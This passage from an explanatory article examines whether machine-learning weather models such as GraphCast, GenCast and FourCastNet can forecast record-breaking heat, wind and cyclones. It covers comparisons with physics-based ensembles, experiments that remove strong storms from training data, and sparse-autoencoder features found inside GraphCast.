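The growing errors still don't prove that there is a cap. Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is 38°C, and actual temperatures vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. On the days that turn out hottest, this ideal forecast is too low by the following amounts on average:

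| Days hotter than | 40°C | 42°C | 44°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 3.1°C | 4.7°C | 6.6°C |

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, but the objection doesn't explain why HRES did better. A forecast drawn at random from the same bell curve would fall short by just as much on average, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

For temperature, much of that advantage may come from the data used to check the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, using two-day forecasts on a coarser grid. When they measured errors against ERA5, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records. When they used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which comes from the same system as HRES, HRES won. HRES predicted the strength of observed wind records better with either reference.

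### Do newer models do better?

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who called the three learned models an "older generation". Their single forecasts smooth out extremes, but an ensemble can give a 20% chance of a record even if its average forecast is well below it.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat records from 2022. One learned ensemble was an operational version of GenCast, and the other was WeatherNext 2, a later Google model trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score. Three days ahead, the learned models' probabilities for records scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between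 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, which means that many of the misses came from systematic errors. The learned models still had better overall scores for records than the corrected ensemble. Their advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where they scored 7% and 10% better than the uncorrected ensemble in three-day forecasts.

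Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. In two-day forecasts, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. For wind, three scored 16% to 19% better, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

The learned models' lead for heat grew when the comparison included only records broken by a wide margin, but this isn't good evidence that the models can extrapolate. The physics-based ensemble predicted such records about eight times too often, so the learned models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 such heat records occurred, counting each grid point and time separately. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

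For tropical cyclones, too, learned models forecast position better than strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, WeatherNext 2's underlying model gave better probabilities for storm position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but both it and GenCast tended to make peak winds too weak. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, so part of the error may come from the training data.

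### Removing the strongest storms

Forecasting a local weather record doesn't always require extrapolation. A temperature that is unprecedented in Norway may be ordinary in Spain, and a global model's training data includes both countries. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* calls this kind of transfer between regions "translocation", and the good forecasts of Dubai's 2024 rain may be an example.

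In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained Nvidia's original FourCastNet to separate transfer from extrapolation. They removed all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons from the training data for one version, and only those in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific for others. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

All versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate on global weather. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, but versions trained without strong storms from one ocean still had some skill there. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong storms that carries over between oceans, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to strong ones. This is better evidence of a limit than the record tests, because the researchers controlled the training data. However,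 FourCastNet is an early model that makes single forecasts, and newer ensembles may behave differently.

Some models can produce storms beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator trained without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first rainfall of each excluded storm and set to continue it as an extreme one, StormGen produced many storms in the excluded range. It may have combined the duration of some training storms with the intensity of others.

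In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting state that would make the storm follow a track like Hurricane Sandy's. In their weather model, the altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Nobody can check whether the real atmosphere would have produced the same storm from that starting state.

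### Inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for physical concepts in GraphCast's eighth layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 512 numbers at each node as a sum of a few patterns called features. In their main example, each node could use at most 32 of 4,096 features.

One feature was active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. It scored 0.48 out of 1 as a cyclone detector, while the best single number in the layer scored 0.01. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. This is only a correlation, and those two features could be tracking the seasons instead, because GraphCast does receive the time of year.

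To test whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts, they strengthened or weakened it at every step of a forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm became stronger or weaker to match, and usually kept roughly the same path. They then checked the balance of forces around the eye,

pressure force = v²/r + fv,

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 25° north and 100 km from the centre, increasing a wind of 40 metres per second by 10% requires about 20% more pressure force. Simply scaling up the whole storm would therefore break the balance, but the altered forecasts largely kept it. Only the largest increase, 50%, produced an unphysical runaway storm. This is evidence that GraphCast has learned how wind and pressure go together, though later layers may have repaired the balance after the change.

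A feature's label can still be misleading. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) removed a feature from GraphCast that is active at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather. The error in two-day forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns rose by 19%, whereas removing another fixed feature that covers a similar area had almost no effect. So GraphCast relies on at least one feature with no recognisable physical meaning.

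They also tested one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with rotation near the surface. In seven rapidly strengthening storms, returning these features to their normal levels reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the rotation feature. Doing the same to features that were active equally often but unrelated to storms changed the predicted fall by less than 0.1 hectopascals.

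Amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best amount of amplification for each storm in hindsight. When they chose it using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unchanged forecast's 6.4. Subtracting the other storms' average error instead gave 2.3. If the feature worked like convection in a physics-based model, a single correction should help most storms. The experiments show that the feature influences a storm's forecast strength, but its label rests only on a statistical association.

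### Approximate dynamics or pattern matching?

These networks may have learned an approximation of how the large-scale atmosphere changes, which works near the weather in their training data. Or they may match patterns without having learned any dynamics. The tests rule out the kind of pattern matching that finds a similar weather map from the past, because it can't explain how Pangu-Weather produced the right wind for an invented pressure pattern, or how GraphCast kept an altered hurricane in balance. But matching small local patterns and combining them in new ways is hard to tell apart from approximating the dynamics.

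The missing butterfly effect fits both readings. It shows that the networks haven't learned the full equations of fluid motion, but even a perfect rule for the average large-scale change over 24 hours would lack the effect, because it would leave out the fast motions that make tiny errors grow. The energy results are harder to explain this way, because the purely learned ensembles do produce small-scale detail, but that detail doesn't change as expected.

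The first reading fits the evidence better, and Sun's experiment shows why the words "near the weather in their training data" matter. The equations of motion are the same for weak and strong storms, so a network that had learned them would not have needed strong storms in its training data. Near past weather, a physical law and a learned correlation can give equally good forecasts. Their forecasts differ when conditions change, as when NeuralGCM simulated a cooling stratosphere in response to warmer oceans.
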